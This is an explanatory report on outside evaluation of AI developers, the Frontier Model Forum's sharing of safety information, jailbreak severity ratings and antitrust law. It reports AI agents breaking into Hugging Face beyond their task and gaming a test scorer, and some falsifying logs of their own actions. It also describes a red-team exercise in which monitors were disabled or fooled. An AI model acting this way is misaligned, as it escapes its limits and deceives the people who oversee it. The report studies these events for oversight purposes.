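The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but METR found that their quality varied and that they could be disabled or fooled. METR does not name the companies with weaker systems in its summary. The most direct evidence came from Anthropic, where a METR employee spent three weeks playing the part of a rogue model and attacking some of the company's monitoring and security systems. The employee disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have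 caught the plan almost at once if they had also been able to read the employee's notes. An AI agent that has to plan in writing would face that difficulty, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

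A rival using a public API could not have reached these conclusions, because they depend on how each company monitors its agents. METR also had information about the models' architecture, and used it to establish that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. That finding predates GPT-6 Astra, which has a looped design.

The pilot was voluntary, and xAI did not take part. An advocacy newsletter, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, argues that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. Evaluators who need a company's permission can study only the companies that agree, but they can test a model without permission if its developer publishes the weights. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, according to its *Featured Research*.

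### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of how well they could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was still investigating when it agreed on 29 July to give outsiders access. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

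OpenAI gave the investigators the messages and files that the agents had exchanged, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and time with nine of its researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the internal model most heavily involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

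Their most important addition was an explanation of why the agents attacked. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part, and they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than for the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake, and were trying to get the scorer to pass them anyway. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in. Some ran experiments that risked their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the results.

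The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands, though all the ones they found were small trials and easy to spot. Any developer that relies on logs to check an agent's claims needs to know that the agent cannot rewrite the logs.

Their questions also led OpenAI to provide better evidence. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the sample was of little use for estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board at all, including some the investigators already had. To check this larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for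 the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

Nobody could have read all of this. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even if each were only 2 million tokens, a person reading 330 tokens a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to have agents read the transcripts. These agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

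The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. Using a competitor's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to send its most sensitive transcripts through that competitor's systems.

Before the investigators published their report, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except a general description of the terms. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged wanting to keep good relations with companies and avoid discouraging them from inviting investigators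 in future. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader blamed OpenAI for these terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not agree.

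The investigation was also narrower than METR had wanted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposed asking whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. In their six days at OpenAI, the investigators did not examine either question or assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI published its own report at about the same time, and the investigators did not see it beforehand or check its claims. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the researchers believe better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, so the questions left out may be the most important ones.

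### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing, are supposed to be in place before an incident, so that they don't have to reconstruct it later from whatever records survive. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

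Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
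| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second | METR |

SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that, at the third level, METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted material.

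These are better terms than the investigators had at OpenAI in August, and they were not easy to get. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The length of access also matters. A developer can prepare for a visit of a few days, but it would struggle to hide a bad practice for months from people who use the same internal systems as its own risk team.

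Anthropic does not give METR customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Withholding architectural details could matter a lot, because METR relied on them in its pilot to judge whether reading a model's chain of thought was likely to work. Anthropic withholds them because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

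An evaluator that works with several companies is also an attractive target for thieves. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only certain employees can see. METR (2026) later disclosed two attempts by outsiders to break into its systems that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either case.

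The other limit is the team's size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Six people keeping up with a company's internal reports while designing their own tests will miss things. Anthropic also chose its own examiner, METR, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator.

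Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR refuses payment, which fits this standard fairly well, though it needs Anthropic's permission to do its work. Anthropic is also working on evaluations with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Faculty may have more trouble meeting the standard, because the reported $1 billion contract between Anthropic and Accenture, if it exists, would be hard to reconcile with financial independence.

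UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that OpenAI promised to follow a similar approach. OpenAI partly did so in a later agreement with four outside assessors, including METR, that covers access to source code. Source code can reveal a model's architecture, so the assessors at OpenAI may see details that METR does not automatically get at Anthropic, depending on which code OpenAI shows them. But Apollo's work at OpenAI has a fixed length and a fixed list of claims to assess, so it has less room to investigate unexpected findings.

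### What a rival notices and what an outsider can see

A rival developer's main advantage in testing is that it has seen its own models misbehave. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for whistleblowing because it had already seen Claude do it. An outside tester can learn about such failures only if companies share their incidents, as the four companies did in METR's pilot. Rivals also have the staff and computing power to run thousands of long conversations.

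But developers are likely to give a rival less access than they give an evaluator. In 2025 each company tested only models that the other's customers were already using. Neither saw the other's monitoring systems or incident records, so neither could judge whether the other would have caught a misbehaving agent. A rival would need a model before its release to find a fault in time to stop it, and a developer has good commercial reasons not to give a competitor its next product.

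Rival developers and independent evaluators both have biases. A company gains when its rival looks unsafe, but when two companies test each other's models, each has a reason to be polite because the other will also publish results about it. An independent evaluator has no product to promote but can lose its access to the models. Because their biases differ, one may reveal a fault that the other plays down.

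It would make sense for developers to give their tests to an independent evaluator, which would run all of them on every company's unreleased models. The companies could then benefit from each other's experience without letting rivals see their models. METR is well placed to do this because it now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. However, its team at Anthropic can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. If that team finds a fault that OpenAI's models probably share, it may need Anthropic's permission to warn anyone.

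## What can be shared without giving away secrets

Anthropic can also warn OpenAI directly about a fault that both companies' models share. Since March 2025 the two companies have had an agreed channel for such warnings, which the Frontier Model Forum runs. The information a company will share through it depends on what the company wants to keep from its rivals and what could help attackers.

### The Frontier Model Forum

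Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The safety requirement keeps out companies with a poor safety record, which may be the ones that most need a warning.

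The forum has three mandates. It identifies good practice and supports standards, for instance with guidance on when a model's biological capabilities warrant extra safeguards. It supports research, partly by managing the AI Safety Fund. It is also supposed to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share safety information with one another.

It does this on a small budget, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. At $300,000 per employee, the 2025 revenue would pay for ten people, so the members' own staff presumably do most of the technical work. Each member has one seat on the board, and most board members work on policy or public affairs.

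The forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, and has a policy against lobbying, as its executive director noted in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies. He did advise lawmakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the forum's, before creating new ones. That may well be good advice, but following it would also benefit the forum.

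### How the 2025 agreement works

The forum took 20 months from its founding to reach a signed agreement. Its staff spent much of that time working with the members' experts and lawyers on what companies could safely exchange. Before the agreement, the forum also tried a smaller form of sharing. It helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several ways of getting around models' safeguards and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

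Under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, a company checks that information fits one of three categories before sharing it. The examples below come from the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The last column is an inference about what else a rival could learn.

| Category | Examples | What a rival might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), poisoned training data | Which of the company's defences are weak |
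| Threats | Who is trying to break in or manipulate a model, by what route, and how to recognise them | What attackers think is worth stealing |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, acting without supervision | What an unreleased model can do |

The agreement is voluntary, so the company then decides whether to share the information. If it does, only other members receive it, not governments, universities or non-member developers, although the forum's founding mandate mentions governments.

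Members may use the information they receive only for the nine kinds of safety and security work that the forum lists in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These include detecting threats, testing models, fixing flaws and writing internal safety policies. For example, a company could use a rival's report of a flaw to generate artificial training examples and fine-tune its own model to resist the same attack, but it could not use the report to make the model better at commercial tasks such as sales.

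That limit is easiest to respect for jailbreaks, which have little use beyond attack and defence, and much harder to respect for information about capabilities. If a company learns that a rival's unreleased model can run a research project for a week without help, it knows this is achievable, and its managers may move researchers onto the problem without rereading the rival's report. Nobody could prove that the managers had broken the agreement, and the managers themselves might not be sure whether they had. A developer that expects this will share information about its capabilities late or describe them vaguely.

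### What members say they have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members successfully shared information in the categories covered, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It says the exchange helped companies make their models safer. Members also used the channel to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

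The update gives no numbers and describes no cases, so an outsider cannot tell how many warnings members exchanged, whether one company supplied most of them, how long they took to arrive, or whether anyone changed a model because of them. In May the forum again reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gave no example. Some details have to stay secret because describing an unfixed flaw could help attackers, but totals would reveal much less. The forum could publish the number of warnings in each category, the median delay between discovery and notification, and the share of warnings that led a recipient to change something.

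Independent testing suggests that defences have spread unevenly. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a July press release from a non-profit that tests models, the same set of attacks produced 448 widely effective jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI is outside the forum, but Google helped to found it. The attacks combined techniques that were already public, so Google did not need a confidential warning to know about them. Google seems not to have decided to build the defences, and an agreement to share information does not ensure that a company will build them.

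The forum plans to pilot sharing with other frontier companies and wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Both would help narrow the gap FAR.AI found, as long as the companies with weak safeguards use what they get.

### Sharing, reporting and response

People often treat a private warning to a rival and a formal report to a government as the same thing. In its May 2026 brief the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities:

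- Information-sharing is continuous and usually voluntary. Companies, researchers and governments exchange findings in the hope of preventing harm.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, generally because a law or an agreement requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, mostly by the developer's own technical, legal and security staff.

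In the attack on Hugging Face, shutting down the agents was response, notifying a government agency would have been reporting, and telling Google how the agents had got out of their test environment would have been sharing. A developer has to contain its agents within minutes or hours and should warn rivals soon afterwards. A regulator may prefer to wait until the company knows what happened.

The forum wants to keep information sharing between companies separate from reporting to regulators. It argues that companies would tell rivals less about flaws if doing so could trigger a duty to report them. It also wants reportable incidents defined narrowly, so that serious cases don't get lost among false alarms, and it would leave near misses to the voluntary channels.

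The argument for narrow definitions is sound, but it also benefits the members, who would have less to tell the authorities. Near misses are often the best evidence that something worse is coming. Under the forum's scheme, six companies might know about a series of near misses while the public and the government did not. A reporting duty that depended only on the event would largely avoid this problem. If a company had to report a serious escape whether or not it had warned anyone, it would gain nothing by keeping the escape from its rivals.

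### Rating a jailbreak

A warning is much more useful if the recipient can tell how urgent it is, but companies disagree about urgency. In the summer of 2026, Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* recounts that the US government then restricted exports of the model, and it was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the flaw minor because less capable models could find the same security holes without any jailbreak. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the forum, but companies that share a private channel can still disagree about how serious a flaw is.

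Outside researchers have the same difficulty. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to his team's findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for fixes and don't promise to act.

In the autumn the forum published version 1.0 of a common scale. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and resembles the scores that security engineers already give to ordinary software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

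| Score | 0 means | 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools or models don't offer | The model is about as useful for attacks as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target only | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
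| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, but capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. For example, a jailbreak that scores 0 for gain and 3 for everything else is of little concern under the framework, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere, even though its scores add up to 9 out of 12. The forum adds that a 0 does not make a flaw harmless and that developers should still deal with it through their ordinary policies.

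A flaw's rating can therefore change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic published a similar draft scale in July that includes a historical example. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to find Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could yet find it. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

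This is a sensible way to measure how much one flaw adds to the danger, but it underrates weaknesses that several companies share. If five models can all be tricked into giving the same help, each developer can point out that an attacker could go to the other four. All five flaws then look minor, although fixing all of them would deny attackers the help. A careless developer can also lower the ratings of its competitors' flaws, since its poorly safeguarded model counts as an alternative. A second rating, for how much danger would remain if every developer fixed the flaw, would deal with this.

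Anthropic's draft bases a jailbreak's severity score partly on how easily attackers can obtain the technique. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 on this measure, and a public one gets the highest score. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity score, which a company could cite as a reason to keep researchers quiet. The forum is taking comments on its own version until 21 December 2026 and advises people not to rely on it before then.

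### Cooperation against distillation

The most specific publicly reported use of the forum's channel is detecting model copying. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is adversarial when a competitor breaks the terms of service by collecting a huge number of answers from a model such as Claude to train a cheaper rival.

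Meserole argued in his testimony that a copied model is a safety risk because it gets much of the original's capability but not its safeguards. Hostile governments can use the copy to speed up their own AI work, and if the copy's developer publishes its weights, criminals can use it unmonitored.

Blocking distillation may have another safety benefit, which Meserole did not mention. In the race model described earlier, a leader can take more precautions when its lead is large. Distillation shrinks leads, so blocking it would give the leader more time, but the benefit depends on the leader using that time for testing.

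The commercial interest is at least as clear. A company that has paid for a frontier model does not want a competitor to get most of the benefit for the price of a subscription. A concern only about powerful models without safeguards would apply equally to companies that publish the weights of models they trained themselves, as Meta, a member of the forum, has done. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each complained publicly about distillation within the same two weeks in February, and by April they were cooperating on it. They could move quickly partly because the channel already existed, but it probably helped that each was losing money to the same copiers.

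The cooperation serves both purposes, which may be why it has worked. Companies have their own reasons to cooperate, as they do with the work on agent reliability discussed earlier, so this is weak evidence that rivals would share something if doing so would lose them customers.

If companies pool their lists of suspicious accounts, they could get in the way of safety research. Someone testing a model for rare faults sends it thousands of unusual requests, which may look a lot like an attempt to copy it through distillation. One mistaken listing could then shut that researcher out of every leading model. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may exchange about distillation under antitrust and export control law.

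### What secrecy protects

Developers keep training methods secret mainly for commercial reasons, because the choice of data, the scoring of answers and the design of the network let one company's model beat another's. But outsiders sometimes need these details to judge safety, as METR did in its pilot.

The public has as much reason as the company to want model weights kept secret. Anyone who steals them has the whole model, and can train away its refusals and run it without monitoring. A sample safety framework from METR includes typical protections, such as encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff and guarding against insiders. Rivals do not need each other's weights to exchange warnings, so keeping weights secret obstructs very little cooperation.

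It is harder to decide whether companies should share information about unreleased capabilities. A company wants to surprise its competitors at a launch, and in the race model, rivals cut safety further when they know exactly how far behind they are. But if a new model can design a pathogen or break into most corporate networks, other developers are probably months from building a similar one, and they need time to prepare.

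Some knowledge is dangerous no matter who has it, such as the answers to test questions about making viruses more harmful. The forum's members have worked out a three-tier scheme for biosafety test results, in which some go to the public, some go only to trusted experts, and the rest stay private. A similar scheme would suit other safety findings. At present, a company can cite both commercial sensitivity and public danger when it withholds something, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason was decisive.

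### Where secrecy has restricted safety work

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The report cited seven current and former employees, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals before publishing, and Fortune (2026) describes a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

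The embargo may have covered few safety papers. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays the researchers' claim that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as well as work that made Google's own models look worse. A paper on a rival's weaknesses is close to what the joint tests of 2025 produced, and OpenAI could have used it. Google could have passed the findings on privately, but other researchers could not have checked them or built on them, and six months is long enough for a developer to replace the model in question.

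The restrictions may also have hurt Google. Fortune cites the data company Zeki, whose researchers think the new rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions for scientists. In the following period Zeki studied, the 12 months to August 2026, a quarter of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic. The timing is consistent with Zeki's explanation, but pay and Anthropic's rise could also explain the pattern.

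Access to models can disappear as well, as it did when Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni led the 2025 paper that asked developers to keep models' reasoning readable. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Sources told The Wall Street Journal that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

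The three replied a week later, in an open letter and in posts of their own. They say they acted in good faith and within the company's norms at the time, and they describe different reasons for their dismissals:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings about the loss of monitorability.
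- Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang says OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and then opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she told the executive immediately.

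Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that they also denied being the source of the leak about GPT-6 Astra's architecture.

OpenAI responded on 9 October with a statement from its research leaders, printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They say that the investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it because they said the company generally keeps employment matters private. They deny that anyone lost a job for raising safety concerns, and they agree with the letter that preserving monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry.

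Outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was. A company with many secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to describe a serious breach, but its silence would also be convenient if the breach was trivial. At least one of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from outside assessment, has not come true so far. OpenAI later signed an agreement with four assessors, including METR.

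Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee who wants to ask an outside expert about a worrying result now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after similar contacts. The employee doesn't know what they did wrong, so the safest choice is to ask nobody. The letter therefore urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers such rules a key early test of the company's intentions. The rules would have to be fairly specific, for instance about which documents an employee may show to METR and who can approve an exception within a day.

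### One flaw, sorted by who could use it

Suppose a developer's testers find a kind of request that gets past the filter meant to block help with cyberattacks. Rival models may have the same weakness, but the developer needs to share only some of what it knows about the flaw with their developers.

| Information | Do rivals need it? | Would it reveal methods? | Could it help attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
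| Which type of safeguard failed, and against what harm | Yes | Very little | A little |
| A severity rating | Yes | No | A little, by showing what is worth looking for |
| Test requests that reproduce the flaw | Yes, or someone to run them | Very little | Yes, directly |
| Signs of an attempt in usage records | Yes | Partly | Yes, because they could avoid those signs |
| A general description of the fix | It would save time | Partly | A little |
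| The filter's code, training data and settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model's weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which companies are still exposed | No | No | Yes |

A developer can share almost everything rivals need to know about a flaw without revealing its own methods. However, if the flaw arises from an unusual design, such as GPT-6 Astra's loops, a rival might need to know about the design to tell whether its own model is at risk. Otherwise, the commercial objection to sharing a warning is weak.

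The risk from attackers is harder to manage, because the test requests are the most useful item for rivals and the most harmful to leak. The developer could send them to a few named people at each company. It could instead give them to a neutral tester, as in the shared evaluations suggested earlier, which would leave one outside copy to protect instead of five.

A hypothetical example shows when sharing is worth the risk. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each month of finding the flaw unaided, and the five rivals would need three months to find and fix it without a warning. Attackers then have a 27% chance of finding it before the rivals fix it. With a warning, the rivals fix it in half a month, which cuts that chance to about 5%. But each rival has a 2% chance of leaking the test requests, which makes the chance of at least one leak nearly 10%. Even if every leak came before the fixes,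 the total risk would be about 14%, roughly half the risk without a warning.

If the rivals receive the warning and do nothing for three months, the risk rises to 34%, higher than if the developer had kept quiet. Adding recipients also makes a leak more likely. With eleven instead of five, the chance of at least one leak is 20%. Before admitting more companies to its channel, the forum would therefore do well to ask them to commit to a deadline for fixing serious flaws. Its published terms set out what recipients may do with a warning but do not oblige them to act on it.

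## What competition law allows

Antitrust law applies to any agreement among competing developers, even a promise to fix shared flaws by a deadline, but such an agreement is not necessarily illegal. Judges treat a shared warning much more leniently than a shared decision to release fewer models.

### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains someone, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

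A company that decides alone to delay a model does not break section 1, because it has agreed with no one. The same is usually true if its rivals notice and independently delay theirs. But an agreement does not have to be written down, and an understanding that two chief executives reach over dinner counts as one.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and the court will not consider their reasons for it.

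Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, usually in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies must then show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

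Public safety does not count as such a benefit in itself. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and judges may not decide otherwise for one industry. An expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the case as a reason not to let antitrust agencies trade competition against safety, and added that the agencies lack the expertise to do so.

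Developers therefore have to defend safety cooperation in competitive terms. They could show that shared tests make AI agents reliable enough for more businesses to buy. That argument is much harder to make for a slowdown, because its purpose is to delay new models.

The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases, the FTC can bring civil ones, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Customers and competitors can also sue, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases. These plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a court finds that a year-long pact made the service worth 5% less, the subscribers have lost $120 million and can recover $360 million.

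### The European rule

Developers that sell in the European Union also have to comply with Article 101 of its main treaty on how the union works. This bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, but exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
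- Every restriction in it is indispensable to the benefit.
- It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

In principle, even an agreement that American courts would condemn outright can qualify, though the most serious restrictions rarely do. Companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions, and prove it if someone challenges them.

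A joint slowdown could arguably promote technical progress if it led to safer models, but it would have trouble meeting the third condition, because the developers would have to show that nothing narrower, such as holding back one model until it passed a test, would work. If every leading developer joined, the slowdown would also have trouble meeting the fourth condition.

The EU also exempts many joint research agreements as a group, because it considers them usually beneficial when the partners contribute complementary skills. Competitors lose this automatic protection if their combined market share exceeds 25%, and the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly would. The three companies could still try to meet the four conditions.

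### Five cases, from low risk to high

Sharing information about a vulnerability carries the least risk. If Google tells Anthropic how a jailbreak works and how to recognise it in usage records, neither company learns what the other will charge or when it will release its next model. The risk rises if the warning includes a launch date or a full account of what an unreleased model can do. Companies that know each other's plans can coordinate without an agreement, so the Frontier Model Forum's members need to be more careful sharing information about "capabilities of concern" than about jailbreaks. Companies can lower the risk by sharing only technical details and by offering the warning to smaller developers who need it.

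Testing each other's models adds little antitrust risk if the models are already on sale, as they were in the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the two companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. Commercial secrecy explains this at least as well. But a competitor with access to an unreleased model does learn roughly what is coming. The companies can reduce this risk by using a neutral tester, or testers who may not discuss the model with their own product staff. They would greatly increase the antitrust risk by agreeing in advance not to sell a model that fails, because the test would then determine what they could sell.

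Courts usually judge a technical standard under the rule of reason. Common definitions and tests help buyers compare products, but a standard can also shut out a competitor. In a 1988 Supreme Court case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its code. They argued that plastic was dangerous, but the Court refused to give them immunity from antitrust law. A standard that required live monitoring of every model would similarly exclude open-weight developers. The risk is lower if those developers can help write the standard, and if it specifies how safe a model must be instead of how to make it safe.

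Agreeing on the minimum safeguards a model needs before release is riskier because it limits what each company may sell. The companies could argue that customers cannot judge safety for themselves, so a minimum raises the quality of what they buy. This defence is stronger if each company sets its own release date and can exceed the minimum. It is weaker if the companies also agree on how to pass the cost on to customers, or refuse to deal with a developer that does not join.

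Companies that agree on a minimum standard must remain free to exceed it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as standardising the filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By the same reasoning, AI developers would take much less legal risk by agreeing that every model must pass a test for biological misuse than by agreeing that nobody will use a stricter test.

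Signatories of September's White House accord have committed to adopting minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. The antitrust risk is low if each company writes its own standards and higher if they negotiate a common set. The government's involvement makes a federal case unlikely for now, but it does not exempt the companies from antitrust law or stop customers from suing.

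Agreeing to delay training or release carries the most risk because it resembles an agreement to limit output. In his 2025 paper, Felstead applies the law to four versions of the coordinated pause proposed by Alaga and Schuett:

- Voluntary pausing: each developer pauses under public pressure but promises nothing to the others. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
- A contract: developers promise one another to pause when a model fails its tests. Courts could well condemn this outright.
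- A common auditor: each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and agrees to pause if any developer's model fails. One company's failure would still stop another's work, but an independent auditor with objective tests would give the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
- A legal requirement: the government orders the pause. Developers that obey do not break antitrust law.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter combines two of these situations. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing with a safer project, but it could hardly assist that project without the other company's consent. Felstead therefore thinks carrying out the promise could create an illegal agreement, depending on the details.

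Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to an agreement to limit output if they have little experience with that kind of agreement or if the product could not exist without joint rules. Sports teams, for example, must agree on how many players take the field. Developers could argue that courts have never dealt with anything like an AI pause, but hardly that frontier models could not exist without one.

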